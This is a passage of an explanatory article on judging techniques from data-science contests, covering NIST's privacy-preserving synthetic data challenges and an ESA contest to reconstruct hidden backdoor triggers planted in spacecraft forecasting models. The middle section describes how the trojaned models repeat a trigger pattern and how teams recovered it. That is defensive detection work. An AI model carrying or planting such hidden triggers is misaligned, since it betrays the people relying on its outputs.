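Graphical models were 27 points better on average, but the two teams that used marginals with public records were about 50 points apart. The formula for the standard error of a difference also applies here if s is the variation between teams and n is the number of teams per technique. These four scores give an s of about 27, so with two teams per technique, the standard error is also about 27. The difference between the techniques is therefore no larger than chance differences between teams would typically produce. If s stayed the same, an organiser would need about eight teams per technique for a 27-point difference to equal two standard errors.

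The broader record is more favourable to graphical models. McKenna's graphical model won in 2019, and N-CRiPT won two rounds with a different version on different data. Wins by two teams are better evidence for the technique than two wins by one team would be, though N-CRiPT could learn from the earlier winner.

### Teams that copy one another

A contest can have far more teams than independent attempts. The European Space Agency's contest on hidden backdoors, held from May to August 2025, had 230 participants in 217 teams. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (March 2026) describes the 45 models they worked on, which forecast measurements from a spacecraft. Nearly all the models had a hidden trigger, a short pattern that would make the model repeat it in its forecasts. Teams had to reconstruct each trigger, and their score was the average error as a share of the trigger's range,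 so lower scores were better.

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner | 0.044 |
| Runner-up | 0.051 |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 |
| Organisers' example method | 0.150 |
| Zeros for every trigger | 0.173 |

During the contest, one participant published a notebook, a document containing a complete working program. The teams in places 15 to 30 copied its solution, and the notebook's author finished above them with an improved version. The top 30 places therefore contained at most 15 different solutions. More than half of the top 30 teams used the notebook's evolutionary search method, but 16 of them had copied it, so this count doesn't show that many teams independently found the method to be the best approach.

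Sharing code helped many teams beat the organisers' example, and the organisers credit public notebooks with getting the contest started. They also withheld their own method for the first month to try to keep early ideas varied. But when an organiser compares techniques, copies of the same code should count as one entry.

The copying also didn't determine who won. The organisers tested the differences between the top 14 teams for statistical significance. They call the order of the first five indisputable, but found no significant differences among the teams in places 6 to 12.

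Their test probably overstates how certain the ranking is. It treated 6,750 values as independent, although they came from only 30 triggers with 225 values each. A team that gets a trigger's shape wrong will usually get many of its values wrong together. In the extreme case, each trigger would count as only one independent value, and the standard errors should be 15 times as large. The third-placed team reconstructed some triggers better than the winner but missed another completely, so its place could easily change with 30 new triggers.

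Differences in computing time also make it harder to compare techniques. The winning program took 13 hours to process all the models, while the runner-up's took one. The winner combined several kinds of search, and the runner-up combined evolutionary search with gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in many small steps. The final scores can't show how much of the winner's lead came from its methods and how much from the extra 12 hours.

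### Better tests of a technique

The most direct way to find out why an entry won is an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a program and leave the rest unchanged. For example, someone could add DPSyn's method of correcting noisy tables to Gardn999's program and score it again. If this closed most of the gap between the two programs' scores, the correction step would explain most of DPSyn's advantage. McKenna and colleagues replaced the step in their winning program that used public data and found that the program's accuracy barely changed.

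Ablations that remove one step at a time can miss steps that matter. If two steps can each compensate for the other, removing either might have little effect, while removing both would ruin the result. Researchers should therefore also test removing steps together, which takes more runs. All the versions need the same privacy budget.

Other researchers can also run the entries on new data, but only if the teams publish usable code. NIST lists four open-source programs from the Temporal Map Challenge. After the contest, its experts helped three teams make their programs easier to use and better documented. N-CRiPT won two rounds, but the list includes no public code for it, so outsiders can't easily check whether it would do well on other data. The same problem arose with pfr. An organiser could prevent this by requiring teams to publish their code to win the main prize.

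To compare techniques rather than teams, an organiser could recruit several teams for each technique and give them the same computing time. Finding enough teams that can build a private generator would be hard, since NIST had trouble attracting enough specialists even for an open contest. An easier option is to have each team run its own method and also tune a rival's, which would show how much the result depends on who tunes the method.

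Researchers can compare techniques without naming a winner. SDNist is a free software package that contains the survey and taxi data from the Temporal Map Challenge and the contest's scoring programs. A researcher can use it to test a new generator at any ε and compare it with the contest's results. Laboratories run the same scoring code, so their scores don't depend on how each one interprets a written description. NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle, which held the 2025 red-team exercise on reconstructing missing details, also lets researchers compare methods openly and names no winner.

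SDNist offers no prize for first place, so researchers have less reason to design a method around one score, and they can publish a technique's weaknesses along with its strengths. But developers can tune their generators to its test data, as they can with most public benchmarks. An organiser can combine a public benchmark with a hidden-data contest by letting researchers develop and compare methods on the public data, then running their finished programs, unchanged, on several new datasets that nobody has seen.
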